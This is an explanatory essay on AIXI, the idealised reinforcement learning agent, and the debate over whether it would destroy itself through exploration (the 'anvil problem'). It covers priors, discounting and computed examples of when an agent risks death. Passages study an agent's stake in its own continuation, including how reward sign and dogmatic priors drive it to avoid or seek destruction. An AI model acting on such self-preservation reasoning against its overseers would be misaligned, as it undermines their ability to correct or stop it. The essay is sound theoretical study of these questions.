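# Why AIXI might destroy itself by exploring, and how its rewards affect this

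## What AIXI is and how it chooses actions

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns any computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its critics argue that such an agent, left unsupervised in a physical body, would eventually run an experiment that ends its own operation. Whether the agent avoids or seeks its end also depends on the numbers used as rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that a version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain death when no reward is below zero, and takes the fatal action when every reward is negative.

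The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, predicts data by considering every computable explanation and giving more weight to simpler ones. Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions whose results arrive over time. Hutter assumed unlimited computing power, so AIXI is a theoretical ideal and not a design for a machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges a wide gap between the theory and current practice.

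### The cycle of action and percept

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means that it learns from numerical rewards. The agent and its environment take turns. At each step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ (such as a camera image) and a reward rₜ.

The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities may depend on the entire history, so an environment can change over time, and a single action can have permanent consequences. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assumption, but AIXI's theory includes them, so the agent is not guaranteed to be able to recover from a mistake.

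### The universal mixture

AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it assigns a weight to every environment in a very large class, roughly all those whose probabilities a program can approximate. The weight on an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed reference computer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example that a few words can describe a string of one million ones, whereas a random string has no description shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with K = 10 starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K = 20 starts with about one in a million.

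The universal mixture, ξ, is the weighted sum of all these environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions)

After each percept, AIXI updates its weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight on each environment ν by the probability that ν assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability that the whole mixture assigned to it.

A case with two candidates shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an agent has a blue button and a red button, and that only environments A and B are in play, with K(A) = 10 and K(B) = 12. The weights stand at 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 once they add up to 1. In both environments the blue button always pays 0.5. The red button pays either 1 or nothing: in A it pays 1 with probability 0.2, in B with probability 0.9. Before any press of the red button, the mixture gives a payment of 1 the probability

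0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

If the agent presses red and receives 1, the weight on A falls to 0.16/0.34, about 0.47, and the weight on B rises to 0.18/0.34, about 0.53. If it receives nothing, the weight on A rises to 0.64/0.66, about 0.97, and the weight on B falls to about 0.03. Pressing the blue button doesn't change the weights, because the predicted result is the same in both environments.

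Hutter extended a theorem of Solomonoff's to AIXI. If the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the sequence of actions the agent takes. Its predictions about actions it never tries can stay wrong forever, as with the blue button.

### Value and the choice of action

The value of a policy is the reward that the agent can expect from the present step onward, with a discount on later rewards. The discount γₖ multiplies the reward of step k, and all the discounts together must have a finite sum. Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … stand for the sum of the discounts from the present onward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, then give the value of a policy in environment ν, after a history h, in recursive form:

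V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ over eₜ of ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ·rₜ + Γₜ₊₁·V(h, aₜ, eₜ)]

The formula adds the immediate reward to the value of everything that can follow, and averages this sum over the possible next percepts. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value on the same scale as the rewards, so a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5 at any step. The discounts determine how far ahead the agent plans. With γₖ = 0.99^k, the next reward gets 1 per cent of the weight and all later rewards together get 99 per cent; with γₖ = 0.5^k, each gets half. A discount of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards gives the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps.

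AIXI replaces ν with the mixture ξ and takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. The calculation works through a tree of possible futures, taking a maximum wherever the agent acts and an average wherever the environment responds. If two actions tie, AIXI can take either.

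AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in the particular environment AIXI is in.

### Exploration without a separate drive

As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores as part of maximising reward: an action that reduces uncertainty can raise the agent's later rewards, and the value function counts those rewards. The agent explores where it expects the information to increase its total reward, and it stops once it is certain enough. It has no separate device for exploration, such as the novelty bonus or occasional random action that many learning algorithms use.

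In the two-button example, red is the worse choice for the next step alone, with an expected reward of 0.34 against 0.5 for blue. But AIXI can also plan to press red once, then stay with red if it pays and return to blue if it doesn't. With the discount 0.99^k, this plan is worth about 0.522, more than the 0.5 from pressing blue forever, so AIXI tries red. With the discount 0.5^k, AIXI doesn't try red, because even if a single press revealed the true environment, that press would be worth only 0.46. The impatient agent presses blue, learns nothing from it, faces the same calculation at the next step and presses blue again. Its reasoning contains no errors, yet if B is the true environment, it forgoes an average reward of 0.9 per step forever.

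The starting weights matter as much as the discount. Switching to another reference computer changes K by at most a constant. This change can matter in the long run for an agent that chooses its own data, though theorists often treat it as harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises results by Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau showing that some choices of universal prior keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and that adding an exploration component can ease the problem. One such component is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

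### Why the probabilities may sum to less than 1

Each environment in AIXI's mixture gives the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to 1 or less. Such an assignment is a semimeasure. If the sum is always exactly 1, as with ordinary probabilities, it is also a proper measure.

The weaker condition comes from the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A program that represents an environment may print percepts for a thousand steps and then compute forever without printing another. For example, a program might toss a coin at some step, print percept x on heads and enter an endless loop on tails, so that its probabilities for the next percept sum to one half. A mixture of proper measures only would have to exclude all such programs, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal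 Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify them. A program can, however, list the members of the full class and approximate their mixture from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, a property called lower semicomputability.

Solomonoff proposed rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 again, but the rescaled mixture loses that property. Most work on AIXI therefore leaves the sum below 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter dispute this.

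Because of the shortfall, we must also choose between two definitions of value that agree for proper measures. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, while the recursive formula above counts every reward the agent receives. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which no further percept comes. The other gives a tiny reward ε, followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, the agent chooses ε because the history with the larger reward ends, whereas under the recursive definition it chooses the 1. Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition in their theorems about death.

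### AIXI is uncomputable

No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. An environment could then contain a copy of that program and use it to predict each action. Suppose this environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as predicted, and 1 at every step from the first departure onward. AIXI's predictions along its own path converge to the truth, so its expected value approaches 0. But the environment is computable, so it starts with a positive weight in AIXI's mixture, and its weight never falls below that level because it predicts every percept correctly. Departing therefore always has an expected value of at least the starting weight. At some point this exceeds the value of staying on the path, so AIXI, which maximises value, departs from the actions the program computed, contradicting the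 assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

AIXI can be approximated in a weak sense. Under the recursive definition of value, there is an algorithm whose answers eventually settle on an action with a value within a small margin ε of the best, but in general there is no way to know when they have settled.

Hutter's own computable relative of the agent, AIXItl, places a limit t on computation time per cycle and a limit l on program length. It works as follows:

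1. Before the first cycle, the algorithm goes through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs for which one of them establishes that the program never overestimates its own expected reward, and it discards those longer than l.
2. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. Each program outputs an action together with an estimate of future reward, and a program that runs out of time receives an estimate of 0.
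3. It carries out the action that comes with the highest estimate, receives the next percept and repeats the second step.

The proof requirement prevents a program from being selected because of an inflated estimate. Hutter shows that, when ranked by justified estimates, the resulting agent ranks at least as high as any single program within the same limits that has such a proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but for which a high estimate cannot be justified. Each cycle takes computation time of order t·2^l, in addition to an initial preparation time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Hutter expected a direct implementation to be feasible for toy problems at best.

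### An agent outside its world

Hutter's formalism represents the agent and the environment as two separate machines. Each has a work tape for its calculations that the other cannot read or alter. The machines interact only through two shared tapes. The agent writes actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Therefore, neither the agent's actions nor events in the environment can change or damage how the agent computes its next action.

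Uncomputability is a second barrier. AIXI's mixture contains only environments that programs can approximate, and no program can run an exact copy of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues therefore list AIXI's inability to consider itself embedded in its environment among the theory's shortcomings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is one recent attempt to fix this, using a class of environments that can include other universal agents.

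A robot has no such separation, because its processor sits in the same world as its arms. This mismatch leads to the anvil problem, the claim that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot represent the possibility that this would stop its computation. Hutter saw a related difficulty early on. A robot whose hardware wears out gradually receives less reward as its abilities decline, so it has a reason to maintain itself and evidence from which to learn how. But if the robot runs on a battery, it may work perfectly until the charge is nearly gone and then stop. It receives zero reward from then on, and has had too little time to learn anything. Hutter concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. He compared the options with the reflexes of lower animals and the protected childhood of humans.

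## The argument that AIXI would destroy itself

The anvil problem began as a comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, some years before 2014. A reader had claimed that, with enough computing time, we could build a working AI from AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that both agents would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He meant that they would test a hypothesis in which the anvil brings a reward, and would not hold back because they could not conceive of an outside event changing how they compute. For the same reason, he thought, AIXI could not comprehend drugs, let alone suicide. He also objected that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it has lost.

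Rob Bensinger expanded the comment into two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in 2014. The first is a story in which engineers find a portal to a universe with unlimited computing power, run AIXI there and reward it for scientific discoveries. It outperforms every human scientist, so they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on itself. Bensinger attributes this failure to Cartesianism, meaning that the agent treats its own computation as something outside the world it models. The term comes from Descartes's separation of mind and body. The second post, *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), is a dialogue in which he defends Yudkowsky's position against Xia, a fictional advocate of AIXI who proposes one repair after another. Bensinger also published anonymous comments from three AIXI specialists, and a long discussion followed under the post.

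### Four premises

Taken together, the comment and the two posts contain an argument with four premises:

1. AIXI tests a hypothesis when the expected reward justifies the test.
2. Some hypotheses in its mixture promise reward after the destruction of its body.
3. No hypothesis in its mixture makes its own computation depend on that body.
4. The agent can never regain what it loses in such a test.

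From these Yudkowsky and Bensinger conclude that an unsupervised AIXI in a physical body would sooner or later destroy itself.

The premise about testing follows from AIXI's definition, as long as we don't take it to mean that AIXI is curious. AIXI drops the anvil only if the prospect of higher rewards outweighs the rewards it puts at risk, so a hypothesis that promises them must also have enough weight. One of the anonymous specialists noted that purely Bayesian agents such as AIXI eventually stop exploring. This counts against the words "at some point", because an agent with a satisfactory routine may never run the fatal test, however long it operates. The specialist regarded stopping as a weakness, because some environments reward only agents that keep exploring forever, but it also helps protect a fragile robot.

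AIXI's mixture contains every computable continuation of the agent's history, so it includes hypotheses that predict reward after the agent's body is destroyed. But it also includes hypotheses that predict reward for standing still or turning left three times. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that hypotheses of reward after destruction have substantial weight compared with those that predict a loss. Bensinger admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect, but offers some guesses. An agent that has always been in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on the lens spoils its view, it might expect a clearer picture once the camera is gone. Or it might expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body no longer limits it.

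No earlier observation can decide between two programs that make the same predictions until the anvil lands. Their relative weight depends on which is simpler, and the commenters disagreed about that. A statistician who writes as Cyan argued that a program with ordinary physics plus an exception for AIXI's hardware needs extra code. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the program in which a crushed computer behaves like any other crushed object should get more weight. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program to which AIXI gives much weight already singles out that hardware, because it must specify which part of the simulated world receives the actions and supplies the percepts. Cyan accepted this but thought such programs could still make ordinary predictions about anvils.

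Neither of them counted the bits, and the answer depends on a rule that the laws of physics don't supply. A program that simulates a room and reads percepts from one computer in it must also specify what to output when that computer no longer exists. It could output zeros, the contents of whatever now occupies the same place, or the view from the nearest working camera. Bensinger holds that for every program that models AIXI's hardware realistically, there are simpler ones that match its record so far and then make different predictions. He gives an intuition for this but no proof.

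### Why AIXI cannot represent itself

The premise that AIXI's computation never depends on its body has the firmest mathematical support, since Hutter's formalism puts that computation on a separate machine. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action, even after the anvil lands. Programs that stop producing percepts complicate the argument, because researchers disagree about whether they give AIXI a usable idea of death.

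AIXI's mixture also contains no exact copy of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the true environment therefore falls outside the mixture whenever AIXI meets another system running AIXI. This limitation comes from AIXI's particular class of environments, and other universal agents may avoid it. Researchers at MIRI constructed a version called reflective AIXI, whose environments may consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs with access to the same oracle will do. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, though the agent still needs unlimited computation.

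Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, a joint AIXI that predicts actions and percepts together as a single sequence, so that the same rules can explain both. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter test the agent's beliefs, called the joint mixture, on a simple environment that returns the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They show that, for some sequences of actions, the mixture never settles on this rule. However, an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment in the class, even against an adversary. Treating the agent's actions as part of the world thus creates new difficulties for learning, but the theorems do not show that the resulting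 agent behaves badly.

### Permanent losses

The loss is permanent for a physical reason, as it would be for any crushed computer that nobody repairs. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that AIXI's mathematics assumes every loss is recoverable, confuses the definition of the agent with some of the theorems about it. Some theorems guarantee good performance only if mistakes are reversible, so they don't apply where an anvil can destroy the agent for good. But AIXI's mixture includes an environment in which the reward is zero forever after the anvil falls, so AIXI can take such a loss into account before it acts.

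Permanent damage matters to the argument because the agent can't correct its mistake afterward. A robot that burns its gripper on a stove can learn to avoid stoves. But if a false hypothesis leads it to try an experiment in which an anvil crushes its processor, the result contradicts the hypothesis, and no agent remains to give that hypothesis less weight.

### Ignorance and inability

The anvil story mixes two kinds of failure. An agent may drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen what falling objects do, or because it cannot represent the danger to itself, no matter what it has seen. Bensinger drew this distinction in reply to a commenter who thought training could reduce accidents to an acceptable rate, as it does with people, and that a self-destructive AIXI would waste only money.

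An inability, unlike ignorance, remains however much data an agent receives. Bensinger argues that AIXI starts with biased beliefs. He concedes that ignorance would be a trivial complaint, since no physical agent can know everything about its surroundings. Bias would be a serious flaw in a theory that its supporters present as a universal standard, because an agent that meets such a standard should make mistakes only when its data are misleading. He also thinks designers might one day remove the bias completely, whereas they could never remove all ignorance.

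In the story, AIXI might drop the anvil because it is inexperienced or because it is biased. Any inexperienced learner might do the same on its first day. It would be evidence of bias if AIXI had watched anvils crush many computers, including computers of its own type, and still expected the anvil to do nothing worse than change what it sees.

Bensinger also changed his account of the inability when questioned. In his earlier post, he had put AIXI's death entirely outside its hypothesis space. Cyan objected that if a reasoner that understands its own embodiment can be a computer program, then AIXI's mixture already contains that program. Bensinger agreed that the mixture contains simulated scientists, and even experts on AIXI who could advise it well. He replied that AIXI can consider every way the physical world might be, but not every way it might itself be located in that world. He expected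 the trouble with the experts to be their low weight. An expert program gains weight only by predicting percepts better than its rivals, and before the anvil falls, simpler programs that make absurd predictions about the aftermath may predict percepts equally well.

Saying that a hypothesis has low weight, rather than that it is missing from the mixture, is a substantial concession, because evidence can raise a low weight but can't add a missing hypothesis. The dispute is then about whether an agent can gather enough evidence of the right kind before it meets the anvil.

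### Acting safely without a self-model

The specialists' main reply is that AIXI can avoid the anvil without understanding its own death. One of them saw no real difference between observations ending and AIXI receiving the same observation, "black" or "nothing", forever with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable environment, so it can consider one in which a blow to a certain computer leads to permanent blackness. It cannot completely understand its own workings, but the specialist doubted that humans or any other agents can.

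The same specialist made a similar argument about hardware damage. Suppose that, after step 718, a fault gives action a₁ the effect of action a₂. AIXI will believe it chose a₁ but see the wrong arm move. An environment with this switch is computable and was in the mixture from the start, so AIXI can learn about the fault as it learns about anything else. Computable distortions of its sensors are no harder to learn about. No computable agent could understand an uncomputable distortion either.

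A commenter called V_V described a program of this kind in more detail. In the simulated world, AIXI controls a single action. After that, AIXI's outputs have no effect, and a subroutine named AGENT makes all further choices. If AIXI drops an anvil on AGENT, nothing is left in the simulation to pursue the reward. AIXI can predict this and spare AGENT, although it never identifies AGENT with itself. V_V acknowledged that AGENT could only be a computable approximation of AIXI. It was also unclear how AIXI would come to give such programs a high weight in a world where mistakes can be irreversible, and V_V suggested that AIXI might need innate knowledge and tutoring, as humans do.

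A commenter called dankane made a similar proposal, in which AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's actions, and concludes that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger accepted the scenario but said that AIXI would regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. People experiment more freely on a useful toy than on what they take to be their own brain. Dankane answered that an agent which expects to lose all influence over its percepts has enough reason to be careful. This seems right as long as AIXI does expect to lose its influence. In the dialogue, Bensinger doubts that it would, because it might think it could keep acting by another route, in this world or in some afterlife.

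Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that learning about the computer it runs on would not make the agent less self-destructive. As the agent learns physics, it may come to explain its movements by the computer that produces them and conclude that its own choices have no effect. If it only partly believes this, its behaviour depends entirely on the worlds where its choices do have an effect, because in the others it doesn't matter to the agent what it does. In the worlds where its choices matter, the agent doesn't care about its hardware, so it is as self-destructive as before.

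Wyeth objects that Hutter's formalism gives each environment program AIXI's actions as an input, so the program doesn't have to compute them. Reading the actions is simpler than deriving them from a simulated computer, so AIXI has no reason to conclude that its choices have no effect as long as its movements match them. This answers the concern about despair, but it also means that in the simplest explanation of AIXI's movements, the computer plays no part in choosing them. AIXI therefore needs evidence that damage to the computer reduces rewards before it has a reason to protect the computer.

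The specialists have a good answer to the claim that AIXI could never treat an anvil as dangerous, but they have not shown that it would learn to do so in time. One of them acknowledged that AIXI, like any learner, might drop the anvil before learning that this was bad. He added that AIXI, unlike human teenagers, explores no more than is strictly rational, so training it might be easier than raising them. Another expected that an AIXI able to observe its own body would model it well enough to reason about changes to it. He also warned that verbal arguments in this area seldom prove anything and called for formal work.

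### Children and believers in souls

Bensinger took the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that a better theory is possible. Cyan replied that his own children would have died or been seriously injured by this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs suitable data as well as a suitable design. He said his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually acquires one, so for him the question is whether it ever does.

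One of the specialists compared a predictor of Solomonoff's type to a child, who begins with an egocentric picture of the world and slowly learns that an objective one is more useful. The predictor could make the same transition, since an objective model can be the shortest way to summarise a long record of subjective experience.

Yet children can learn that they will die by seeing or hearing of other people's deaths and recognizing that they are similar. AIXI may be unable to make this comparison. Bensinger describes himself as one mind among many, who can watch others suffer brain damage or take drugs and infer what would happen to him. He argues that AIXI cannot reason this way even about a physically identical twin, because neither agent appears in the other's mixture.

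Two commenters considered the case of the twins. The first, cromulented, pointed out that if AIXI watches an anvil crush its double, its own percepts continue, so the event is just one more observation. The second, matheist, then imagined connecting the machines so that each could read the others' observations and rewards. When an anvil crushes one machine, the rest receive garbage from its connection. They might infer that the same rules govern all the machines, and avoid anvils.

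AIXI would learn more from this experiment than from watching across the room, because it would see what the anvil does to a machine's percepts and rewards as well as to its casing. The experiment also avoids part of Bensinger's objection. AIXI can't predict exactly what its twin will choose, but it doesn't need to in order to predict what an anvil will do to the twin's circuits. It must still get from "the line from that machine carried garbage" to "everything I receive will be garbage". People make the corresponding inference without ever having observed their own death. Whether AIXI would make it depends on whether one rule for all machines is simpler than a rule with an exception for the machine at the centre of its experience. Cyan and itaibn0 disagreed about this.

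Hutter instead compares AIXI to humans who believe in immaterial souls. In conversations that Wyeth has reported, Hutter maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because humans believed in such souls for most of their history and mostly got along fine. A commenter on Bensinger's post likewise thought that AIXI's expectation of endless percepts resembles what most people believe about an afterlife.

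V_V's observations about religious people weaken this comparison. Believers wear helmets where heavy things may fall, go to hospital when they are ill and spend a great deal of money on staying alive. Religious bans on suicide explain only some of this caution. Belief in an afterlife seems to have little influence on how people treat their bodies, presumably because pain and fear mostly determine this. Human dualists therefore show that an agent with a mistaken theory of its mind can survive if something else protects it. AIXI has no such protection. It acts only on its predictions and rewards, so a false prediction about the anvil directly affects its choice of action.

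Wyeth also reports a stronger argument from Hutter that does not rely on souls. An agent with a camera sees itself act, just as a person can see their own hand while writing. AIXI would learn to predict these images and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This is the part the anvil would destroy, but the camera can still show where it is and how similar equipment responds to a blow.

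### An agent on several machines

The commenter itaibn0 proposed a case in which AIXI could learn about destruction from its own experience. Suppose the agent runs on several machines that are in different cities and share all their data. Whenever something destroys a machine, the agent can no longer observe or act in that machine's city. Would it then behave irrationally about the destruction of all its machines?

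Another commenter, lmm, agreed that the agent would discover that when a certain building in New York is lost, its view from New York goes black and commands sent there have no effect, though the city carries on as usual. But lmm did not see why the agent should care, or how it could distinguish its own machines from allies that helped it. Itaibn0 replied that even an agent that understood its embodiment perfectly would have no reason to protect its machines if losing them did not hinder its goals. Itaibn0 added that a machine's movements follow the agent's output more closely than an ally's do, and that if an ally passed on only true information and carried out every request, the agent should value it as it values a part of itself.

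The case gives AIXI's defenders a series of similar events leading up to the fatal one, which the original story lacks. In an example with ten machines, each contributes 0.1 to the total reward as long as it works. Accidents destroy four of them, and the agent sees four black screens and a total reward of 0.6. The simplest rule that fits is that a destroyed machine yields a black screen and no reward. If the agent applies this rule to all ten machines, it predicts only black screens and zero reward from then on. A program that makes an exception for the last machine needs additional code, and if that takes 20 bits, the program's weight is about a million times smaller. So AIXI can predict the equivalent of its own death by extrapolation.

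Itaibn0 claimed only that AIXI can handle possible death reasonably. In this simplified case, the machines share a single stream of percepts, with blanks in place of broken sensors, and nothing cuts the cables between them. If something did, the agent would split into several agents, and itaibn0 was unsure what they would learn. The agent can also survive the first nine losses only if the remaining machines keep computing its actions correctly, so it experiences the loss of eyes and limbs but never a disturbance of its own reasoning.

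The result also depends on how the rewards reach the agent. In the example, each machine earns its own share, so every loss reduces the total reward. Suppose instead that a human operator sends the full reward to whichever machines still work, as long as the task gets done, and that a few machines are enough to do it. The agent then loses nine machines without any drop in reward, and the simplest rule it can infer is that destroying a machine doesn't reduce the reward. That rule predicts that the rewards will continue even after the tenth machine is destroyed.

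## How much exploration is fatal

Even if AIXI wrongly predicts that its rewards will continue, it has no reason to destroy its last machine unless it expects to gain by doing so.

### When AIXI takes a fatal chance

Suppose that AIXI earns 0.5 at every step and can count on earning it forever. It also has one chance to run an experiment. With probability 0.1, the experiment reveals a way to earn 1 forever. With probability 0.4 it changes nothing, and with probability 0.5 it kills the agent. If we ignore the one step that the experiment takes, an agent that counts death as zero reward forever values the experiment at

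0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent refrains. Another agent may file death under "nothing changes", like the agent that lost nine machines without any drop in reward. For that agent the experiment is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

and it proceeds.

AIXI would probably hold some of both beliefs. If it expects a share f of the fatal outcomes to change nothing, it values the experiment at 0.3 + 0.25f, which is more than 0.5 only if f is above 0.8. In this example, only a strong bias towards expecting harmless outcomes would kill the agent. A weaker bias would be enough if the experiment were more promising. With a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of no change, f would only have to be above 0.2.

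The decision to explore also depends on the agent's current reward. Suppose an agent counts death as 0 and receives a reward of b per step, and the experiment has probability p of raising that reward to 1 forever and probability q of killing the agent. The agent runs the experiment if the expected gain, p(1 − b), is greater than the expected loss, qb. At b = 0.5, success must be more likely than death. At b = 0.9, it must be more than nine times as likely. At b = 0.1, the agent accepts a risk of death almost nine times as high as its chance of success. AIXI is therefore most likely to risk death when its current reward is low.

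An agent can understand death perfectly and still risk it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of only 0.2 and knows, from reliable data, that modifying its hardware will raise its reward to 1 forever with probability 0.3 and kill it with probability 0.7. If death counts as 0, the modification has an expected reward of 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the agent goes ahead.

An agent may also accept a small risk repeatedly. Suppose a safe routine gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while a dangerous one gives 0.6 but carries a 1 per cent risk of death after each step. With the discount 0.9^k, the dangerous routine has a normalized value of about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous routine at every step and is certain to die eventually, after 100 steps on average. With the slower discount 0.99^k, the dangerous routine's value falls to about 0.30, so the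 agent keeps to the safe one. Death from the dangerous routine would not be evidence for the anvil problem, because the agent made no error about its own nature.

All these figures depend on rewards ranging from 0 to 1, with death counting as 0. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead, death would count as the best possible reward.

### A prior that forbids exploration

When AIXI has no relevant data, its estimates of such risks come from its starting weights. Those weights can also stop it from exploring at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any computable policy we choose, such as "do nothing", because AIXI expects zero reward forever if it deviates.

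They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and give extra weight to one environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, ν produces the same percepts as ξ, with the same probabilities. At the first deviation, ν switches to a reward of 0 and never switches back. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still counts as a universal mixture, since every environment in ξ keeps some weight.

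An agent that follows the policy never finds out whether the threat is real, because ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything it sees. So their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 and 0.01 when ε = 0.01. With these weights, any deviation is worth less than 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward under ξ. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's value under ξ is above 0.01.

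Such a prior keeps the agent away from the anvil if the chosen policy avoids anvils. But the theorem holds for every computable policy, including one that drops the anvil at step 1,000. If that policy's expected value under ξ is above ε at that step, AIXI drops the anvil because it expects a permanent loss if it doesn't.

We can't dismiss dogmatic priors merely by requiring the reference computer to be simple. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for ε = 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 additional bits to imitate the original one. The number of bits the original needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends partly on the length of the policy's description, and "do nothing" is short. We could insist that a reference computer be easy to translate to and from a trusted one, but someone has to choose the trusted one. Leike and Hutter regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural,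 but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### AIXI can stop exploring too early

With an ordinary prior, AIXI can also explore too little to learn how to act well. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the best attainable in every computable environment. Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

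A small example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows how this happens. An agent with the discount 0.9^k has two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never pays, 1/4 that it pays from the start, 1/12 that it pays from the next step, and so on with ever smaller numbers. If the agent tries the second action at the start and gives up if it fails, its expected value is

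0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5. So the agent must explore early in its life.

Suppose the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and receives nothing. The probability that this action never gives reward is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If the second action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

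Where some experiments are fatal, however, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

### Optimal from the current position

Theorists who want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior have turned to asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter define in two versions. Both concern the gap between the best value that any policy could attain from the current history h and the value of the agent's own policy π:

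gap = V*(h) − V^π(h).

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to 0.

The weak version allows an agent to make serious mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough, and it does not rule out fatal ones. For example, an agent that makes mistakes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 in its first million steps, and the proportion keeps falling.

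Both versions count a trapped agent as optimal. Suppose an agent could have received a reward of 0.9 at every step, but at step 10 it enters a pit where every action gives a reward of 0. From then on, the agent's value and the best value attainable from inside the pit are both 0, so the gap between them is 0. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they introduced the definitions and thought it was unavoidable for learning in environments with permanent consequences. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could even become weakly optimal by seeking out traps, because the best policy inside a trap is easy to find.

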